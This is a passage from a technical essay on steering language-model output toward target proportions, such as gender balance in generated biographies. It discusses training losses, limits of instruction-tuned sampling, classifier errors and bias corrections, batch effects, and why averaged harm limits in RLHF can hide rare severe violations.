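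The relax loss has an advantage when the share itself matters most, because it measures the share in every batch. With fixed coefficients, nothing in the training objective directly corrects the share if the coefficients are slightly wrong or the model has not fully matched the target they define.

Smith and colleagues also tested six professions that were not used in training: sheriff, judge, accountant, dancer, athlete and baker. The imbalance fell substantially for some, but the stories did not reach an even split. Training on eight prompts therefore did not teach the model a general rule of balance. A publisher who cares about a particular group of prompts should include them in training, or at least measure the balance of the resulting stories afterwards.

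### Stating the proportions in the prompt

Smith and colleagues had asked in their prompt for male and female characters with roughly equal probabilities, which reduced the imbalance but left much of it for training to remove. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this kind of failure in isolation. In one test they told OpenAI's gpt-4o to answer "1" half of the time and "5" the other half, and never "2", "3" or "4". It answered "1" in all 200 separate calls, which satisfied the pointwise part of the instruction but not the distributional part.

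The model's answer depended on the percentages in the instruction. Told to answer A with probability 70% and B with 30%, it always answered A, and with the percentages swapped it always answered B. Without any instruction, A led B by 6.5 nats in the model's internal scores, and the 70/30 instruction widened the lead to 14.75. A publisher could flatten the probabilities by raising the sampling temperature, which divides all such leads by the same number. But turning 14.75 nats into a 70/30 split takes a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

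Jang and colleagues repeated the test on five other models. The table gives the share of the most common answer for three of their targets.

| Model | 1 or 5, half each | A 70%, B 30% | 1 to 5 equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| gpt-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 83% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 99% | 86% |
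| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 99% | 61% |
| gpt-5.4 | 65% | 77% | 46% |

All six models produce one answer too often, but the size of the error varies widely, and gpt-5.4 comes fairly close to the 70/30 target. The "cannot" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for instruction-tuned models in general. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and the results for single digits and letters may not hold for long texts.

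Instruction tuning seems to cause much of the gap between a model's output and the target. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance, the share of the output that would have to change to match the target, for three families of small models. It averaged about 0.20 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned versions. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers published the model after every training stage, the distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and then 0.44. The base models had worked examples in the prompt and the tuned ones did not, which could have distorted the comparison. But the distance also rose steadily when the researchers kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the weight changes from instruction tuning.

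The same models could describe the distributions well. When gpt-4o listed 20 answers in one call, or wrote down the probabilities for a program to draw from, the distance fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This suggests that the publisher could easily work around the problem by having a program toss a coin to decide whether to request a biography of a woman or of a man, so that each call has to meet only a pointwise constraint. But the publisher would have to choose the categories in advance and specify how often each combination occurs. Asking for a property can also change much else about the text, as it did with the prompted "amazing" texts, so the result may not resemble the information projection.

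Jang and colleagues suggest changing the training instead, for example with a loss that compares the output with the stated distribution, or with rewards that depend on a whole group of answers. They did not try either. MaD-RL, which Kulkarni and colleagues used to keep five languages in balance, already bases its rewards on a group of answers. The relax loss applies the same principle to a batch of stories.

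### Where the remaining error comes from

A trained model can miss its targets because of an error in fitting, representation or optimisation. In a fitting error, the tilt's coefficients are wrong, so even a perfect copy of the tilt would have the wrong moments. The remedy is more base samples or a stricter stopping rule. In a representation error, no setting of the network's weights reproduces the tilt, and the remedy is a different network or a filter. An optimisation error occurs when training stops before it has found the best weights, and the remedy is longer or better training.

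Published results rarely separate the error from fitting the coefficients from the error from training, though some figures limit how much fitting could contribute. Khalifa and colleagues stopped fitting once the estimated moments were within 0.1 of the targets. When the only target was 50% women, the final miss was 0.133. The search for the coefficient could have stopped at 40%, in which case training accounts for only about three of the 13 missing points. In the other experiments, the final moments missed the targets by 0.18 to 0.33, so nearly half of the smallest miss and most of the largest must have another source. They could have settled the question by reporting the moments of the fitted tilt, which they had already computed. Their use of nucleus sampling may also have shifted the shares.

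Purely pointwise constraints have no coefficients to fit, so any shortfall comes from representation or optimisation. In Khalifa and colleagues' 17 pointwise experiments, average compliance was still rising when training stopped after 30,000 steps, so at least part of the shortfall came from optimisation. In the Gemma comparison, Smith and colleagues gave both fixed-coefficient methods the same estimates, so fitting cannot explain the small difference between them. The relax loss reached 94%, so a network of this size can represent nearly balanced shares for eight professions.

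Clear cases of representation error are mostly theoretical. Besides the logical puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues mention a rule that accepts or rejects a text based on its hash, a scrambled number computed from its characters, so that about half of all texts pass with no discernible pattern. Conditioning on this rule produces a target that diverges from the base model by only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and rejection sampling needs an average of two drafts per text. Yet it would be very hard to train a network to write only texts that pass. A target can therefore be hard to learn even when its divergence from the base model is small.

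A final filter corrects the shares, whichever error caused them to miss the target. If 36.7% of the biographies are of women, the publisher can get an even split by keeping all of those and 58% of the biographies of men, which retains 73% of the drafts. Filtering the untrained model's drafts to an even split would retain only 15%. By the Pythagorean identity, filtering also reduces the output's divergence from the target distribution by exactly the divergence of the filtered model from the unfiltered one.

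The hybrid target requires every text to be about sports and half to be about women. After the 7% of texts that are not about sports are discarded, between 27% and 34% of the rest are about women, depending on how many of the discarded texts were. To reach half, the publisher then has to drop between half and two thirds of the texts about men, which still leaves 50% to 64% of the original drafts.

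## What can still be wrong when the targets are met?

Suppose the publisher can sample from the exact information projection, with no fitting or training error. Every moment in the specification is then on target. The output can still disappoint, because each target controls only the average of one measured feature, and the base model determines everything else.

### Side effects on other proportions

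In the running example, half of the biographies are now about women, but only 32% of the sports biographies are. The share of sports biographies has also fallen from 20% to 15.6%, although reducing it was not a target. Both results occur because the tilt preserves proportions among texts with the same feature value.

The tilt multiplies the odds of a woman against a man by nine in every field. In sports, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, which makes the share of women 32%. In other fields, they rise from 9 to 71 to 81 to 71, which makes it 53%. The overall share of women is 50%, but neither sports nor the other fields are balanced.

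The share of sports falls because the base model writes about sports less often in its biographies of women than in those of men. In general, if m is the base share of women and r_w and r_m are the rates of some other property among women and men, that property's share changes by

(μ̄ − m)(r_w − r_m)

which is 0.4 × (0.100 − 0.211) = −0.044 for sports.

By the same formula, the tilt doesn't change how biographies of women or men portray their subjects. If the base model mentioned marriage in 60% of its biographies of women and 20% of its biographies of men, the tilt would leave both rates unchanged. The overall share of biographies mentioning marriage would still rise from 24% to 40%, because more of the biographies would be about women.

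The publisher can predict such effects before any training, but only for properties it thinks to check. The weighted sample used to fit the coefficients also gives the new share of any other property, without generating more text. If a shift is unacceptable, the property needs its own target, which increases the divergence and the number of texts needed for fitting.

### Half women within sports

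Suppose the publisher asks for half women among the sports biographies only. That is a condition on a ratio, E[φ_sports φ_women] / E[φ_sports] = 0.5, and a ratio is not a moment. Multiplying by the denominator turns it into one:

E[φ_sports (φ_women − 0.5)] = 0

The new feature is 0.5 for a sportswoman, −0.5 for a sportsman and 0 for everyone else. The tilt multiplies the base weights of the first two groups by e^(λ/2) and e^(−λ/2), so they are equal when e^λ = 19. Each is then √(0.01 × 0.19) ≈ 0.044. The other biographies keep their combined weight of 0.80, and the share of sports becomes

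0.087 / (0.087 + 0.80) ≈ 9.8%

Half the sports biographies are now about women, but there are only half as many sports biographies. To see why, write s for the share of sports. The divergence from the base model splits into a part for changing s and a part for rebalancing the sports biographies:

D(p‖a) = s ln (s/0.2) + (1 − s) ln ((1 − s)/0.8) + 0.83 s

The figure 0.83 is the divergence, in nats, of an even split from the base model's split of 5% to 95%. Every sports biography adds this divergence and no other biography does, so the solution with the least total divergence has fewer sports biographies. A model that never wrote about sports would also satisfy the equation, since both sides would be zero.

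### The Judy Benjamin problem

Philosophers know this effect from a puzzle about belief in van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981). Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost in a war game. The terrain consists of Blue territory, which is friendly, and Red territory, each with a headquarters area and a second company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Then an officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its headquarters area. What probability should she now give to being in Blue territory?

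Most people answer that the probability that Judy is in Blue territory is still 1/2, because the message is only about where in Red territory she might be. Minimising the divergence from her old beliefs gives 53%. If the officer's figure is 7/8 instead of 3/4, the answer rises to 58%, and it approaches 2/3 as the figure approaches 1. Red territory corresponds to sports in the earlier example, and its probability falls for the same reason.

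Peter Williams gave the first reply, which appears in a footnote to the same article. If the officer's figure is exactly 1, Judy learns that she is not in Red second company's area. That leaves three of the four equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so ordinary conditioning gives 2/3 for Blue. If the answer were 1/2 for every other figure, it would have to jump to 2/3 when the figure reached 1. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of a justification for the odd result.

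In *Probability Update*, Grove and Halpern (2013) defend the answer of 1/2. They treat the message as a fact about the officer's beliefs, and let Judy start with a uniform distribution over all the ways he might divide his probability among the four areas. Under that distribution, his probability for Blue territory is independent of how he divides Red territory, so the message doesn't change her estimate of it, and if she trusts him her own probability stays at 1/2. They avoid the jump by reading a figure of 1 as "within some tiny margin of 1". They concede that they could have made other assumptions, including other notions of "uniform", and conclude more generally that nobody should apply divergence minimisation blindly to every statement that mentions a probability.

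The dispute has continued. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) argues for Jeffrey's rule, which assigns new probabilities to a set of exclusive cases and keeps the proportions within each case unchanged. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) and *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) defend the answer that minimises divergence.

A publisher doesn't have to settle this, because it decides what the output should be and can also set a target for the share of sports. Judy, in contrast, is trying to work out what to believe about a place she can't see. Holding Red territory at 1/2 in her problem gives probabilities of 3/8 and 1/8 for the two Red areas and 1/4 for each Blue area, which is the popular answer. The table shows how the extra target changes the biographies.

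| Requirement | Sports | Women in sports | Women overall | D(p‖a), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Half women overall | 15.6% | 32% | 50% | 0.511 |
| Half women in sports | 9.8% | 50% | 15% | 0.120 |
| Half women in sports, 20% sports | 20% | 50% | 19% | 0.166 |
| Half women overall and in sports | 14.7% | 50% | 50% | 0.523 |
| Half women overall and in sports, 20% sports | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0.533 |

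In this example, a publisher who already wants half women overall can also balance the sports biographies by gender and restore their share with only 0.022 nats of additional divergence from the base model. If the publisher doesn't mind how many biographies are about sports, 9.8% is the correct share for the original targets. Sports biographies are scarce in large base-model batches where half of them happen to be about women, because a small group is more likely than a large one to be balanced by chance.

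### Separate targets for separate prompts

The effect also disappears if the subject comes from the prompt. When users ask for a biography of an athlete, their requests determine how much of the output is about sports, and the model can't meet its target by avoiding the subject. Write w_c for the share of requests with prompt c, and p_c and a_c for the steered model and the base model given that prompt. The quantity to minimise is

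Σ_c w_c D(p_c‖a_c)

Since the w_c are fixed, each prompt is a separate problem. Smith and colleagues set their gender targets prompt by prompt for children's stories, and *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 39 occupations. Side effects within a prompt remain. If the base model's female athletes are mostly tennis players, generating more women to balance the athletes by gender will also increase the share of tennis players.

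Separate targets require a separate coefficient and a separate sample for every prompt. The publisher needs about 1,900 texts to estimate the coefficient for a prompt with 5% women as precisely as 1,000 texts would for a prompt with 10%. Balance also carries over only partly to professions outside the training set.

Setting one target for the average over all prompts would save this effort, but a model can average 50% with any amount of imbalance on individual prompts, as long as the errors cancel out. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender. A model that made half of the occupations entirely female and the other half entirely male would still average 50%.

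The errors in that audit ran in both directions. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women, while men were overrepresented among truck drivers and electricians. Whether women were overrepresented overall depended on the method. A plain average across occupations showed that they were, but a regression put their share 6.1 percentage points too low in the occupation with the median share of women.

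A single coefficient for all prompts also can't change which occupations have more women than others, because it adds the same amount to the log-odds of a woman in every occupation. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten models that wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of the characters, yet in all ten models the ranking of occupations by gender followed people's stereotypes more closely than it followed employment statistics. Chen and colleagues suspect that later training pushed the models towards women across occupations, since the older GPT-2 XL wrote about men 82% of the time.

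Their overall measure averages signed deviations from a benchmark, so a surplus of men in one occupation can cancel a surplus of women in another. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute deviation in each occupation before averaging. For two occupations with shares of 20% and 80% and a target of 50%, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.3. When they trained models with direct preference optimisation towards an even split, the absolute average was 0.500, the maximum. Practically every occupation had only one gender, yet the signed average could still have been near zero.

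Even a perfectly balanced model would have an absolute deviation of about 0.04 by chance with 100 texts per occupation. The best result that Jiang and colleagues report for an even split, 0.046, is therefore close to perfect.

### When the classifier is wrong

In practice, the program that computes the feature makes mistakes, which we have ignored so far. For example, the pronoun test that Khalifa and colleagues used could count a man's biography as a woman's if it dwells on his wife. One of their published samples introduces an actress and then calls her "he", so even a human reader might be unsure of the person's gender.

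Take their base rate of 7.4% women, and suppose that the classifier recognises 90% of the biographies of women (its sensitivity) and mistakes 5% of the biographies of men for biographies of women. These two error rates are invented. Out of 10,000 texts from the base model:

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really about a woman | 666 | 74 | 740 |
| Really about a man | 463 | 8,797 | 9,260 |
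| Total | 1,129 | 8,871 | 10,000 |

Only 59% of the texts labelled "woman" are about women. This figure, the classifier's precision, is low because there are so many texts about men that the classifier can mislabel. Of the texts labelled "man", 0.8% are about women.

The tilt acts on the label and preserves proportions among texts with the same label. Both percentages therefore stay the same, and when half of the texts carry the label "woman", the true share of women is

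0.5 × 59.0% + 0.5 × 0.8% ≈ 30%

A filter that accepts only texts labelled "woman" raises the share of texts that are actually about women to only 59%, because filtering does not change how often that label is correct for the base model's texts. Two in five of the accepted texts are about men, even though all of them pass the test.

The publisher could compensate by raising the target for the label to 84.5%. Half of the biographies would then really be about women, but at a divergence of 1.43 nats instead of the 0.65 that would be needed with a perfect classifier. More than a third of the output would be biographies of men that the classifier mislabels as biographies of women, and these may well be odd texts.

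Improving the classifier is better, provided the publisher reduces its false positive rate. Cutting that rate from 5% to 1% raises the true share from 30% to 44%, while raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% raises it to only 31%. When a property is rare, false positives cause nearly all the error, and reducing them usually requires more labelled examples or a slower, more accurate classifier.

### Checking with an independent measure

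This problem can't be detected using the label that steered the model, because the model meets its target by that label. It can occur even when the classifier is highly accurate. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) compared automatic classifiers' labels with human labels for thousands of generated faces. A classifier with about 97% accuracy still misstated one generator's gender share by 5% of its value, a larger margin than some published improvements in fairness.

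The usual remedy is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends when one language model grades another:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The correction works for the base model, where it gives (0.1129 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 7.4%. For the tilted model it gives 0.45/0.85 = 53%, when the true share is 30%. The correction assumes that the error rates have not changed, but the tilt raised the probability of every text labelled "woman", including mislabelled texts about men, and so increased the false-positive rate from 5% to 29%. For the filtered model the correction gives an impossible share of 112%.

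A similar problem arises when evaluators take a judge's error rates measured on one model's answers and apply them to another model's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well a judge model told right answers from wrong ones by subtracting its false-positive rate from its sensitivity. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Using the same error rates for different models could even make the worse model look better.

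The correction also fails when the measured rate is at an extreme. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was zero or less. Only independent human labels could show how many defects there were.

The publisher therefore needs a second measure, applied to texts from the final model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly says that, when estimating error rates, the validation texts should come from the population under audit rather than from whatever set is available. Reading 100 biographies by hand would put the share of women at 30%, plus or minus nine points, enough to rule out 50%. With 1,000 biographies, the margin would be about three points.

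A second classifier takes less labour, but it helps only if its mistakes have different causes from the first one's. A classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would measure 30.4%, and the correction would then give the right answer. Another program that counts pronouns would repeat the first one's errors. Chen and colleagues inferred gender in their stories from the main character's name, because pronouns may refer to someone else and first-person stories may have none for the main character. Their method agreed with hand labels in 98.8% of 3,000 stories. A name check would suit a model steered by pronouns, if someone first tested the check on that model's texts.

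### Small batches

A model can meet its target exactly and still show a reader a skewed sample, because a moment is an average over the whole distribution and the reader may see only ten texts. Suppose each text is a biography, with an independent probability of one half of being about a woman. The probability that all ten are about men is 1 in 1,024. Exactly five are about women in only 25% of such sets, and at least eight are about the same gender in 11%. If a site showed ten biographies to each of a million visitors, about 980 visitors would see only biographies of men.

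The publisher can fix this by not sampling the biographies independently. It can assign five places to women and five to men, shuffle them, and fill each place from the matching part of the tilted distribution. Every batch then has exactly five women, and each biography, taken alone, still follows the tilted distribution. With the running example's base model, this takes about 50 drafts, no more than sampling ten texts independently would.

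*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports that, with its method, Claude wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men in 21 of 25 occupations. If the gender in each story had been drawn independently with even odds, that split would be expected in only about four occupations, so the stories in a batch must have depended on one another. Van der Linden and colleagues instead sent every request in a separate context so that the models couldn't balance one answer against another. The two designs measure different things, so a good result in one doesn't imply a good result in the other.

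Coordination requires one system to control the whole batch. It can't help when ten strangers each ask for one biography and later compare them.

### Rare but severe violations

A low average can hide severe violations, just as it can hide unbalanced prompts. Suppose 5% of a base model's texts break a rule against insults, and one violation in 50 is a threat of violence. A tilt that lowers the violation rate to 0.1% reduces all violations by the same factor, so one in 50 is still a threat, which leaves 20 threats in every million texts.

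Limiting the average of a graded harm score still allows some texts to be very harmful. If harm runs from 0 to 1 and its average must not exceed 0.001, one text in 1,000 can have the maximum score if the others score 0. Allowing negative scores makes this worse, because very safe texts can then offset dangerous ones, as with limits on an average loss.

Safe RLHF, a training method that maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm, has this weakness. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of such training. The paper replaces the cost C of each response with max(C, 0) before averaging, so that safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. An average of zero then means that every response complies, just as a moment of 1 means that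 every text meets a constraint. With this change, only a few responses per batch remained unsafe.

Because *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) averages over responses before penalising only a positive result, safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. The paper rejects a worst-case limit on every response because the single worst response would drive the training and make the optimisation brittle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model will probably satisfy its limit. But that limit applies to expected harm, so even a model that is certain to satisfy it could occasionally produce a disastrous response.

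The publisher can instead define a separate feature for threats, set its target to zero, and enforce that target with a filter. If the detector catches 90% of threats, the rate falls from 20 per million to two. A stricter threshold would catch more threats, but also discard more harmless texts and require refitting the other coefficients.
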